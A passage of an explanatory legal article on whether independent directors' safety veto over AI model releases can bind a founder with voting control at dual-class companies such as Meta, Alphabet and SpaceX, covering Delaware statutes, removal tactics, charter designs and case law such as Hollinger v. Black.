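# Can a board safety veto bind a controlling shareholder in a dual-class company?

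## What is a board safety veto, and what does voting control give a founder?

A board safety veto is the power of named directors, or of a board committee, to stop the release of an AI model even if management and the other directors want to release it. Such a veto is hard to make durable at a company with a controlling shareholder, or controller, because the directors who hold the veto owe their seats to the controller, whom they may have to refuse. A controller is a person or group with enough votes to decide director elections and ordinary shareholder votes. Several large AI developers have a controller, and most of them are dual-class companies, which have two or more classes of shares with different voting power. This structure lets founders sell most of the company and keep most of the votes.

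Suppose a company of this kind has nine directors. Three are independent, which under stock exchange rules means they lack certain specified ties to management, and they form a safety committee. Company policy requires the committee's approval before any new model is released. In testing, the latest model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the committee votes unanimously against release. The founder, who is also chief executive and has 60% of the votes, thinks the testers are overcautious and wants to launch this month. Whether the launch happens depends on company law and, to a surprising degree, on which document sets out the committee's power.

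### Who decides what

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on fundamental changes to the corporation, as Petrucci explains in *The Contractual Limits of Control* (2025), and a controller's influence comes from those rights. Launching a product is not a shareholder decision, so a founder with 60% of the votes, or even 99%, has no right as a shareholder to order a release.

The board has authority over the business. It appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the company from day to day, and it can delegate some of its powers to a smaller committee of directors. In principle the board can also dismiss a founder who is chief executive, but in practice this power rarely matters. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, told Reuters that removing a chief executive is usually the board's decision and that controllers protect themselves through their power to replace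 the board (*SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Miami Herald).

The founder's votes therefore give only indirect power over a release. In the example, the founder can vote to remove the three directors but cannot release the model by shareholder vote. Somebody still has to approve the launch after the directors are replaced, and the new directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care. Most of the legal argument about a veto concerns this difference between the power to replace directors and the power to release the model.

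Not every release goes to a board vote. Directors of a large company meet a few times a year, while its engineers release models and updates all the time. Unless a rule sends the decision to the board, officers make it, and the founder is often the most senior officer. A safety veto must therefore bring the release and its test results to the named directors beforehand, and take away the officers' authority to go ahead without those directors' approval.

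That second part distinguishes a veto from a right to be consulted. Directors with a right to be consulted receive the file, ask questions and give an opinion, and then someone else decides. The two can look identical for years, as long as everybody agrees. The difference shows when the directors say no or don't respond. Under a veto, a missed meeting or a tied vote means the model is not released, whereas a consultation is complete once the directors have had a chance to speak. A power to delay falls between the two and may be worth having, but a founder who can wait out a thirty-day delay will still get the launch.

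### The voting arithmetic

The common arrangement gives founders shares with ten votes each and the public shares with one. Say the founder owns a fraction x of all the shares, all of the ten-vote kind, and everyone else has one-vote shares. For every share in the company the founder casts 10x votes and the others cast 1 − x, so the founder's part of the vote is

10x / (10x + 1 − x).

If a founder holds a fraction x of the shares, with ten votes per share while all other shares have one, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10x is greater than 1 − x. This happens when x is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1% of the shares. With 5% of the shares the founder has 34.5% of the votes, and with 20% the founder has 71.4%. Nonvoting shares lower the threshold further because they drop out of the count. If half of the company's shares are nonvoting, the founder needs only about 4.5% of the total.

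Under this arithmetic, a founder's control can erode if the founder sells shares or the company issues new voting shares to pay for acquisitions or staff, since either moves x towards the threshold. A veto in such a company might outlast the controller. In another design, a single share carries a fixed percentage of the vote by formula, however many other shares exist, so the veto can't outlast the controller. To hold 50.1%, that share must cast 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, votes for every vote carried by the other shares, and its vote count rises automatically as new voting shares are issued. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders jointly hold such a share, which has no economic rights. Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how that majority vote is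 cast.

A founder who controls a company with a small stake also bears only a small share of any loss in its value. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) express this as an inequality in *Controllers Unbound*. If a controller owns a fraction α of the company and gets a private benefit B from an action, the controller gains as long as the company's value falls by less than B/α. They have self-dealing in mind, but the inequality applies to anything a founder values personally, including the satisfaction of beating a rival to a launch. A founder with 13.5% of the shares who values the launch at $100 million comes out ahead even if it reduces the company's value by $740 million. Harm to people who own no shares enters the calculation only through lawsuits and lost business.

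Unequal voting rights are no longer unusual among newly listed American companies. The finance professor Jay Ritter keeps the standard count of American stock market listings by share structure. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's figures for 2025, when 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all newly listed companies, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Petrucci cites a figure of 26.9% for the five years to 2024 from an earlier edition of the same data. One year with 31 technology listings is a small sample, but the trend is clearly upward. Investors have had little reason to object. Ritter found that technology companies listed since 1980 with unequal share classes did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with one class did 2.4 points worse. That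 may only be because founders with the best companies can demand the most votes.

### Control and release decisions at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. He held about 13.5% of all shares, based on the share counts in that document. The formula above gives 60.9% of the votes for that stake, slightly too high because he also holds a few one-vote shares and other people hold a few ten-vote shares. Meta could issue roughly 1.2 billion more one-vote shares, over half as many as now exist, before he lost his majority. Issuing the nonvoting stock that Hoffman (2026) describes in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* would not reduce his share of the votes at all.

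Zuckerberg's votes decide some questions against the wishes of most other Meta shareholders. At the 2026 meeting, a proposal on the company's dual-class structure got 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

Meta's founder can decide who sits on its board, even though most of the directors count as independent. Nasdaq classes Meta as a controlled company, meaning that one person, group or entity holds over half the votes for directors, and so doesn't require it to have a majority of independent directors. Meta chose to have one anyway, and eleven of its twelve nominees in 2026 counted as independent. A committee of independent directors must also recommend anyone the board nominates. But the bylaws let shareholders nominate their own candidates, and the founder's votes decide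 who wins. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that independent status offers little assurance, because a controller can interview candidates until it finds two who are likely to go along, and can replace them if they don't. Their argument is about deals in which the controller has a conflict of interest, and it predicts directors' behaviour from their incentives without counting actual refusals. But directors' incentive to go along with the controller is no weaker when the decision is about safety.

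The responsibilities that Meta lists for its standing board committees don't include a veto over model releases. The audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including for generative AI. The risk and strategy committee, formed in June 2025, reviews strategic initiatives with management and makes recommendations to the board; it met twice that year. These are powers to review and advise, whereas the board has given committees binding powers on other subjects: one must approve the auditor's work in advance, and another approves executives' pay.

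Alphabet, Google's parent, has two founders with large voting stakes, while Meta has one. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% on 6 April 2026. Neither controls the company alone, but together they have 52.7%. Shareholders elect all of Alphabet's directors annually and can remove them with or without cause. A director who lost the confidence of one founder could keep their seat with the support of the other. That is more protection than any director at Meta has, but it depends on two longtime colleagues disagreeing.

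In October 2025 Alphabet's board set up a risk and compliance committee of three independent directors. The committee reviews legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, approves changes to the code of conduct, and can investigate with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. Its listed duties do not include approving model releases, although Alphabet presents the list as incomplete. Boardroom Alpha notes that the ballot at the June 2026 meeting included a shareholder proposal on the board's oversight of AI. Alphabet's directors recommended voting against every shareholder proposal, and the founders, who together hold a majority of the votes, can defeat any of them.

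SpaceX belongs in this group because it bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk has more voting control there than Zuckerberg has at Meta. SpaceX's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put his share of the votes after the offering at 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, and SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they did. A later count in *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, includes options and restricted stock and gives him 48.4% of the shares and over 85% of the votes as of 30 June.

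Musk could drop below half of SpaceX's total vote and still choose most of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, points out in its protest letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), that holders of the ten-vote Class B shares, voting by themselves, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. It adds that only these holders can remove Musk from the board and his posts. There is no sign of a board veto over xAI's models. SpaceX also said in the prospectus that it would use the exemptions for controlled companies, so it need not have an independent majority from which to draw a safety committee.

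Filings by Meta, Google and xAI do not make clear who gives final approval for a release. Each company has published a safety framework, a company policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. The company can revise its framework, whoever the framework names as the approver. Requiring approval from a committee of directors in the framework would be a start, but the founder's side could remove that requirement.

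### Five places to put a veto

The simplest option is a board resolution or a committee charter, which sets out a committee's terms of reference and is separate from the company's charter. A majority of the board can quickly create a safety committee this way, and can abolish it just as quickly. In June 2025, for example, Meta's board disbanded its audit and risk oversight committee and its privacy and product compliance committee, and replaced them with two others.

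Bylaws are the company's internal rules on matters such as meetings, elections and committees. A veto in the bylaws would bind the board more firmly than a board resolution would. But Delaware lets shareholders change the bylaws without the board, and in a founder-controlled company the founder's votes decide the outcome. Bebchuk and Kastiel find that 76% of American controlled companies by number, and 92% by market value, are incorporated in Delaware. The big exception is SpaceX, a Texas corporation that listed in the same month they presented those figures.

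The company charter, or certificate of incorporation, takes precedence over the bylaws. In Delaware, both the board and the shareholders must normally approve an amendment to it, so a founder needs the directors' cooperation, at least until there are new directors. A charter can also provide for a class vote, a separate vote of one class of shares whose approval is necessary whatever the other classes want. Petrucci coded 325 charters from companies with several share classes and found a network of limits on controllers, including approval rights for particular classes and requirements for more than a simple majority. Many dual-class companies also have a sunset clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a set time or event. Bebchuk and Kastiel reviewed charters with such clauses and found that they commonly didn't require public investors to approve a change, so a controller could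 remove the limit without their consent. A controller could remove a safety veto from the charter in the same way unless its drafters prevented it.

In a contract, the company, the founder or both could promise another party, such as an investor or a foundation, that no model will be released over the committee's objection. The founder can't cancel that promise by winning a vote, because the other party has to agree to end it. How a court would respond to a breach is a separate question. An agreement between only the company and the founder is weak, because the founder may end up making the decisions for both parties.

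Finally, a veto can rest on law, either a statute or a regulator's order. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, already has an order requiring Meta to run a privacy programme that an independent assessor checks every two years. The order also sets independence and competence requirements for members of Meta's audit and privacy committee. It concerns privacy and gives the committee no say over AI releases, but Zuckerberg can't override it with his 60.8% of the vote, because shareholders have no power to cancel a federal order.

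### Four tests

Each of these arrangements, and the more elaborate ones built on them, can face the same four questions.

If the founder alone can undo a board safety veto, directly or indirectly, the veto is only a consultation procedure. A founder who can replace the board can undo a veto that only the board can repeal, by electing directors who will repeal it. The same applies to a veto held by three named directors if their successors inherit it, because the founder can choose the successors.

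The speed at which a founder can remove the veto matters because a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them for download. If the founder removes the veto for a single day and releases a model, restoring the veto won't undo the release. Delay has some value even when the founder eventually wins, because a few weeks give directors time to resign publicly or seek an injunction, and give regulators time to ask questions. At Meta, every director stands for election each year, so a founder can get the chance to change the whole board within twelve months just by waiting. Meta's charter does provide for staggered three-year terms, under which only a third of the seats come up each year, but these start only when the ten-vote shares no longer carry a majority of the votes, by which time the danger from a controller has largely passed.

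If the veto is set out in a committee's terms of reference, the board can remove it quietly, because it can amend those terms with little notice outside the company. Replacing directors of a listed company, or amending its charter, leaves a public record that journalists and employees will read. Publicity doesn't stop a determined founder with 82% of the votes, but it makes removing the veto more damaging for the founder, particularly if customers, staff or governments have relied on it. It also determines whether anyone learns of the removal before or after the release.

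Enforcing the veto in court requires someone with both the legal right to sue and a reason to do so. The three directors might qualify while they are in office, but the founder may already have removed them. Ordinary shareholders might sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, but companies can make these suits very hard to bring. SpaceX's planned bylaws required a shareholder to own 3% of the company before bringing one, a requirement the Council of Institutional Investors objected to. At the offering price, a 3% stake would be worth about $50 billion.

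## How could a controlling shareholder remove the veto?

A founder with most of the votes can repeal the rule that creates a safety veto, or replace the directors who exercise it. In a Delaware company with an ordinary charter, either can take less than a day.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives the board authority over the business, and only the statute or the charter can make exceptions. A founder therefore can't pass a bylaw ordering the company to release a model. Section 141(c) lets the board delegate its power to a committee, except on a few matters such as changing the bylaws. A committee can therefore lawfully make the final decision on a release, but only while the board leaves it that power.

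In the earlier example, the company has nine directors, three of whom form the safety committee, and its founder holds 60% of the shareholder votes. If the veto rests on a board resolution, the founder and four other directors can end it without using any shareholder power, because their five votes are a majority of the board.

The founder also has enough votes to repeal a veto in the bylaws. Under section 109 of the Delaware Code, a charter can let the board change the bylaws too, but it can't take that power away from the shareholders. A new bylaw might also override a veto created by board resolution, since section 141(c) allows the bylaws to define a committee's powers. But repealing the veto doesn't give the founder a majority on the board. Five directors who oppose the release can still order the chief executive not to launch, and can dismiss a chief executive who ignores them. The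 founder then has to replace directors to go ahead with the release.

### A removal in one day

Suppose the company hasn't listed its shares yet, its charter keeps the statutory defaults, and every director stands for election each year. On 1 March 2027 the safety committee votes against releasing the new model. The founder asks the full board to dissolve the committee and loses five to four, because two directors who aren't on the committee vote to keep it.

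On Tuesday morning the founder signs a written consent that removes the five opposing directors and elects five replacements. Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code allows the holders of a majority of the votes to remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. Section 228 allows them to act by written consent "without a meeting, without prior notice and without a vote". The changes can take effect as soon as the signed consent reaches the company, and the founder can deliver it by hand to the head office. The company must then promptly notify the other shareholders.

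The founder needs the replacements because a board meeting normally requires a majority of all the seats, here five of nine, and only four directors would remain. Section 223 lets the remaining directors fill vacancies even when they are too few to hold a meeting, so the founder and three allies could also choose the newcomers themselves. Because those four would be less than a majority of the board, holders of 10% of the voting stock could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an election, but the founder would win it. A founder who also distrusted the three allies could remove all eight other directors and, as the sole remaining director, fill their seats.

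The new board then dissolves the committee. Under section 141(f), directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent. Nine directors who support the founder can do this in minutes, but a single holdout would force the founder to call a meeting, perhaps by video the next day. The statute allows people to sign before they become directors, provided that they are in office when the consent takes effect, no more than 60 days later. The founder's own consent can also take effect on a future event, such as a committee vote against release. Every signature could therefore be in place before the committee met.

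On Tuesday afternoon the company's officers release the model. Section 225 allows any shareholder or director to ask the Court of Chancery whether the removals were valid, but a ruling on Thursday would come too late.

Federal securities rules make the process slower for a listed company. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved a new charter by written consent on 20 October 2026. Meta's other shareholders will get a notice but no ballot. Under Rule 14c-2, the federal rule that Meta cites, such a decision can't take effect until at least 20 calendar days after the company sends the notice. A preliminary filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can add ten more days. With both waiting periods, if the founder in the example signed on 2 March, the removals would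 take effect on about 1 April.

The outgoing directors could use that month to fight back, but the delay comes from federal disclosure law, and the Delaware statute doesn't require one. A founder who ignored the federal rule would risk a securities case, but the removal might still be valid under Delaware law. The rule also doesn't help when the founder already has five friendly directors, because the board can vote to dissolve a committee without a shareholder decision, so no notice is required.

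### Charter terms that slow the founder down

By forbidding written consents, a charter can delay the founder by anything from ten days to about a year, because the founder then needs a shareholder meeting. Under section 211, the board can call a special meeting, and so can anyone the charter or bylaws authorize. If the founder can call one, the minimum notice under Delaware law is ten days. If only the board can, the founder has to wait for the annual meeting. If the directors put that off, the Court of Chancery can order it once it is 30 days overdue, or 13 months after the last annual meeting if the company set no date.

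A staggered board gives more protection. Section 141(d) lets a company divide its directors into up to three groups, with one group up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. In the example, the founder is one vote short and needs to replace only one opponent. That could take until the second annual meeting if the first group up for election were all allies, but no longer, because two elections cover six seats and the founder's side holds only four.

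The founder can get around a staggered board by adding seats, unless the charter fixes the number of directors. Otherwise the bylaws set the number, and the founder can change the bylaws. Adding two seats to the nine and filling them with allies turns a 5–4 defeat into a 6–5 win without removing anyone. So a charter with a staggered board also has to fix the board's size and limit who can fill new seats, because the founder could repeal these terms if they were in the bylaws.

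Neither of the main obstacles currently applies at Meta. Its controlling shareholder can act without a meeting, as the October consent shows, and its directors' staggered terms haven't begun.

### Steps that need the board

Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a charter amendment has to start with the board, which must adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Shareholders therefore can't initiate one themselves, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. Mergers, moves to another state and sales of the whole business also require board approval. A shareholder also has no right to choose the members of a committee, which is the board's job.

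All of this protects a veto only while the directors stay in office. After Tuesday's consent in the example, the new board could propose deleting the veto from the charter at ten o'clock, the founder could approve the change by consent at eleven, and the company could file it with the state that afternoon. Meta followed the same sequence in October, when its board adopted a new charter and the controlling shareholder then consented to it. Meta planned to file the charter about a day after the consent, although it chose to delay the effective date until 19 January 2027. Its directors were not forced to act, and a special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change. But the paperwork would be the same after a purge, so a determined founder would need perhaps one extra document to remove a charter veto that had no further protection.

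### The strongest charter design

A better charter has to keep the safety directors in their seats, and it has to make their veto hard to delete.

Section 141(d) allows a charter to give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, on whatever terms it sets out. Suppose the charter creates 100 Class S shares, none held by the founder, and lets their holders elect three directors. Under section 141(k), only the Class S holders can remove those three directors without cause. If one of the seats falls vacant, section 223 lets the remaining Class S directors fill it. The founder cannot do either with 60% of the ordinary votes.

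The veto's survival then depends largely on who holds the Class S shares. (Lawyers call a tiny class with such powers, or a single such share, a golden share.) The founder mustn't be able to buy them or have the company issue more of them to an ally. Section 242 gives a class its own vote on any increase in its authorised number of shares, but a charter can waive that vote. This charter should keep the vote and authorise no more Class S shares than the company issues at the start.

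The directors also need power over the release itself. One way to provide it is to give them extra votes, which section 141(d) permits. If the three Class S directors have two votes each and the other six directors have one, the three can block a release by voting together, because the other six have only six of the twelve votes, which is not a majority. For any two Class S directors to be able to block a release, each of the three needs six votes. The three would then hold 18 of the 24 votes, so the charter would have to limit the extra votes to model releases to keep them from controlling every board vote. It would also have to fix the size of the board, because each new seat would dilute their share of the votes.

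A flat prohibition is simpler. Sections 102 and 141(a) allow a charter to limit the directors' powers and to assign some of those powers to particular people. The charter could bar anyone from releasing a model on the company's behalf without written approval from two of the three Class S directors. Officers then can't avoid the veto by keeping a release off the board's agenda, and an empty seat or a missed meeting makes approval harder to get. The clause should name the Class S directors, rather than "the safety committee", as the holders of the veto, because a hostile majority of the board might change the committee's membership.

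To protect these clauses from amendment, the charter can require more than a simple majority of the votes to change them. Under section 242(b)(4), the company can repeal such a requirement only by the same larger vote. If the founder has a fraction f of the votes and the charter demands a fraction s, the founder must win over

(s − f) / (1 − f)

of everyone else's votes. A founder with 60% who faces an 80% threshold needs half of them. Shareholders who don't bother to vote count against the change, because the threshold applies to all outstanding votes. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's 82.3% would clear an 80% threshold without help, and even a 90% threshold would leave him needing only about 44% of the other votes. A threshold that looks safe at the start can also fail later if the founder's share of the votes grows. Requiring the separate approval of the Class S holders avoids both problems, since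 it doesn't depend on the size of the founder's stake.

Section 242(b)(2) gives a class of shares its own vote on amendments that would harm its "powers, preferences, or special rights", but the Delaware Supreme Court reads those words narrowly. Fox and Snap amended their charters to protect officers from damages claims for carelessness, without a separate vote by the holders of their nonvoting shares. Those shareholders sued, arguing that the ability to sue officers was one of the powers of their shares. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, rejected the argument, although the lower court had seen considerable merit in it as a plain reading of the statute. A class vote protects only the powers and rights that the charter gives to that class, including those that are part of every charter by statute, so it does not cover the ability to sue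 for carelessness, which comes with owning stock in general.

Seitz relied partly on a 1942 case about Dickey Clay, a company that had authorised more shares of a class that ranked ahead of its common stock. Of the common shares voted, most were cast against the change. The court held that the common stockholders had no right to a separate vote, because the amendment worsened their position relative to the other class but did not change the rights attached to their own shares.

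On this reasoning, public shareholders would get no class vote on abolishing a safety veto, however much they valued it, because the veto belongs to certain directors and isn't a right of the public's shares. The Class S holders would get a vote on losing their power to elect directors. But they might not get one on an amendment that left them their three seats and either removed the veto or enlarged the board from nine seats to thirty, because the founder's lawyers could argue that the Class S shares themselves had lost nothing. A carefully drafted charter avoids this argument by expressly requiring Class S approval for any change to the veto, the directors' votes or the size of the board.

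### Ways round the charter

The founder and allied directors could remove the veto by merging the company with an empty subsidiary created for the purpose. Under section 251 of the Delaware Code, a merger agreement can replace the surviving company's whole charter. The section requires only board approval and a majority of the outstanding votes, and does not generally require a separate vote by each class of stock. The six ordinary directors can outvote the three Class S directors, and the founder can approve the merger with 60% of the votes.

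Two Delaware cases determine whether a merger can remove the veto. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), the holders of some preferred shares had a class vote on charter changes that harmed them. Warner was merging with Time, and the deal would convert their shares into new ones. The Court of Chancery held that they had no vote, because the harm came from the merger and their clause covered only amendments. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), a company planned to merge into its own shell subsidiary, which would have eliminated its preferred shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the preferred holders did have a vote, because their clause covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A charter that protects a safety veto without those words, or something equivalent, leaves the veto open to removal by merger.

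The controlling shareholder could try to convert the company into a corporation of another state. Section 266 of Delaware's corporation law allows this with board approval and a majority of the outstanding votes. The plan of conversion can include new governing documents that omit the veto. If a company was incorporated before August 2022, a charter clause that restricts mergers also restricts conversions, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. For an AI developer incorporated since then, the charter must explicitly mention conversions to restrict them.

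De Fontenay's *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma* recounts how controllers have moved companies out of Delaware, with Tesla going to Texas and TripAdvisor and Dropbox to Nevada, after which Delaware changed its statute in controllers' favour. Shareholders challenged the TripAdvisor move, and in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed it under its most lenient standard, partly because the move would not help the controller escape any pending or threatened lawsuit. A founder who moved the company during a dispute over a release would have a weaker case.

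SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, so a safety veto over xAI's models would depend on Texas law. Some Texas defaults restrict a controller more than Delaware's do. Shareholders can't act by written consent unless they are unanimous or the charter allows less, and amending the charter normally takes two thirds of the votes. Neither rule would constrain Musk much, since he has enough votes to win at a meeting and meet the two-thirds threshold alone.

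**Removal for cause.** Under Section 141(k), only the Class S holders can remove a safety director without cause. Removal for cause seems to follow the general rule, which requires a majority of all the votes. The founder could therefore accuse a safety director of misconduct and use the 60% to remove them. Delaware courts limit this power. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the Court of Chancery held that directors must receive specific charges and a chance to answer them, and that failing to cooperate with the company's president was not cause. Blocking a launch in good faith shouldn't be cause either, because the charter puts these directors on the board to do that. But a director might be removed first and have to win that argument afterward.

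The founder gains less from such a removal than it might seem, because the Class S side chooses the successor. Under a flat prohibition, the model also stays unreleased while the seats are empty. A charter can further limit such removals by defining cause narrowly, for example as a felony conviction or a court's finding of disloyalty. Section 225 already allows the Court of Chancery to remove a director on similar grounds.

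Moving the model may be the easiest route, because it can be done without changing the charter or replacing directors. Section 271 of the Delaware Code requires a shareholder vote only when a company sells, leases or exchanges "all or substantially all" of its assets. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* describes a 1995 case, *Thorpe v. Cerbco*, in which a subsidiary that made up 68% of a company's assets and was its main source of profit met that test. A single model at a company with large data centres and an advertising business would fall far short of it. The company could also license the model, or hand over a copy of the weights and keep the original. A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no shareholder vote, whatever its size, unless the charter requires one.

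A subsidiary has its own charter and its own directors, whom the parent company chooses. If the veto covers only releases by "the corporation", the founder's allies can move the weights to a subsidiary and release the model from there. A similar problem can arise when a company creates a holding company above itself under section 251(g), which normally requires no shareholder vote. The holding company must copy the old charter, but the operating company beneath it has to keep only the old requirements for shareholder approval, which don't include a veto held by directors.

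Drafters can close these gaps by defining a release to include publication by any subsidiary, and any sale, licence or copy of the weights that would let someone not bound by the veto publish them. A transfer to another company that the founder owns might also be self-dealing, which courts examine more closely.

If a chief executive tells an engineer to upload the weights despite a veto, the charter makes the release unauthorised. That gives the safety directors grounds to go to court and the engineer a reason to refuse, but the charter cannot physically stop the chief executive from giving the order.

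### Getting the charter adopted

Adopting any of this after the company has listed normally requires the founder's cooperation. A charter amendment needs a majority of the outstanding votes, so a founder with 60% of them can block one by not voting for it. Zuckerberg would have to approve a binding veto at Meta, and one couldn't pass at Alphabet if Larry Page and Sergey Brin both opposed it. Drafters have a better chance before the founder has secure control, such as at the company's founding or when investors in an early funding round can still set conditions.

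The one exception is that many charters authorise the board to create new series of preferred stock and set their rights by resolution, without a further shareholder vote. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, pointed out that a board could use this authority to issue a single share carrying approval rights and the right to appoint directors, and that those rights would then count as part of the charter. (The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the decision, which concerned a contract that gave such rights to a founder.) In principle, a board that feared its founder could create Class S shares in the same way and issue them to an outsider. It would have to finish before the founder learned of the plan and removed the directors, and then defend the move in court. It is hard to imagine directors chosen by the founder doing this.

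The table shows what a founder with 60% of the votes needs to undo a veto, and the shortest time it would take if the charter had no terms that slow removal. The times for a listed company include the federal notice period where it applies.

| Where the veto is | What the founder needs | Unlisted company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution, with most directors on the founder's side | One board vote | Hours | Hours |
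| Board resolution, with most directors opposed | A written consent replacing directors, then a board vote | One day | 20 to 30 days |
| Bylaw | A written consent repealing it, and new directors if the board still opposes the release | One day | 20 to 30 days, or hours if a friendly board can amend the bylaws |
| Charter, with no special protection | A board proposal and a written consent, after replacing the directors if they refuse | One day | 20 to 30 days |
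| Charter, with Class S directors and a class vote that covers mergers, conversions and transfers of the model | The approval of the Class S holders | The founder can't do it alone | The founder can't do it alone |

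## Would a Delaware court stop the removal?

A Delaware court would probably let the founder replace the safety directors if the founder honestly disagrees with them about the risk and has some basis for that view. The founder is more likely to lose after deceiving the board, breaking a promise to it, or acting for a financial benefit that other shareholders won't share. Either way, the directors need a court order within hours, because in the earlier example the founder signs the consent in the morning and the company releases the model that afternoon.

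### Lawful steps with a wrongful purpose

Delaware judges first ask whether the statute, the charter and the bylaws permit a corporate act, and then whether the people behind it met their fiduciary duties. The founder's written consent passes the first test, so the safety directors have to win on the second.

The leading authority for the second test is *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). Chris-Craft's directors expected a hard fight to keep their seats, so they brought the annual meeting forward and moved it to a more remote place. Their only real defence was that neither the statute nor the bylaws forbade this. The Delaware Supreme Court made them restore the original date. It found that management had tried to use the corporate machinery to stay in office and obstruct its challengers (reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Problem of Incumbent Control*). In *Coster v. UIP Companies,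 Inc*, Chief Justice Seitz (2023) repeats *Schnell*'s statement that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

*Coster* concerned a property services company whose two shareholders each owned half and could not agree on directors. One of them, Marion Coster, asked the court to appoint a custodian. The board then sold a one-third stake to a longtime employee for about $41,000, which broke the deadlock and removed the grounds for a custodian. The courts upheld the sale because a custodian with the broad powers Coster wanted would have given business partners the right to cancel contracts the company depended on, and because the board had long promised the employee a stake.

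Wolters Kluwer's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review* sets out the test that Seitz adopted for boards that interfere with a vote. A judge first asks whether the board faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted from proper rather than selfish motives. The judge then asks whether the response was reasonable in relation to that threat and neither coerced shareholders nor made their vote pointless.

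In a controlled company, this test may well help the founder. If the safety directors hear that the founder is about to remove them, and the board quickly adds seats for friendly directors or issues special voting shares to an outsider, the founder can sue under *Coster* as a shareholder whose vote the board has weakened. Seitz also recounts *Blasius Industries v. Atlas* (1988), in which directors honestly believed that a challenger's plan could bankrupt the company and added two seats to keep control. They lost because a board can't justify blocking a vote by claiming to know better than the shareholders. Safety directors would have to show that they were stopping a dangerous release and had weakened the founder's vote no more than necessary to stop it.

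### The controller who abolished a committee

The best precedent for the safety directors is *Hollinger International v. Black* (Strine, 2004). Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International, which owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*, through a chain of holding companies. The chain had 72.8% of the votes and 30.3% of the equity, and Black's own economic stake was only about 15%.

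In 2003 a large shareholder demanded an investigation of more than $70 million in payments to Black and other executives. After independent directors looked into the payments, Black signed a settlement in which he agreed to resign as chief executive, repay money, and stay on as chairman to lead a search for buyers for the company or its assets. He also agreed not to sell his holding company in the meantime, except in narrow circumstances.

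Black broke the agreement almost at once. The Barclay brothers wanted to buy the *Telegraph*, and he hid their letters from the board while he negotiated to sell the brothers his holding company instead. The independent directors considered a rights plan, or poison pill, which would make the purchase prohibitively expensive by diluting the buyer's stake. Black's holding company then changed the bylaws by written consent. The new bylaws required the board to be unanimous on any significant decision and abolished the committee that was deciding how to respond to the sale.

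Strine, then a vice chancellor, held that the bylaws were lawful. The company had argued that only directors could abolish a committee they had created, but he rejected this because bylaws rank above board resolutions. A bylaw could therefore also abolish a safety committee that rests on a resolution. But he struck down the bylaws as inequitable because their purpose was to stop the board from protecting the company against Black's wrongdoing. He also blocked the sale and upheld the rights plan, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2005.

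This ruling helps the safety directors less than they might hope, because Strine relied so heavily on the broken agreement and the deceit. He observed that Black could have "played it tough" before signing anything, by having the holding company remove the entire board. He thought Black would probably have been free to sell the holding company if he had been candid and there had been no settlement. He also noted that his ruling left the controller's majority intact for any contested election. A founder who has promised nothing and tells the directors plainly why they are being removed has done few of the things Strine held against Black.

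Strine also had to distinguish *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld similar bylaws. In that case, a new majority shareholder had changed the bylaws to require unanimous board decisions so that the directors could not dilute its stake. The shareholder had done nothing wrong and was defending control it already had.

### The board that asked for protection first

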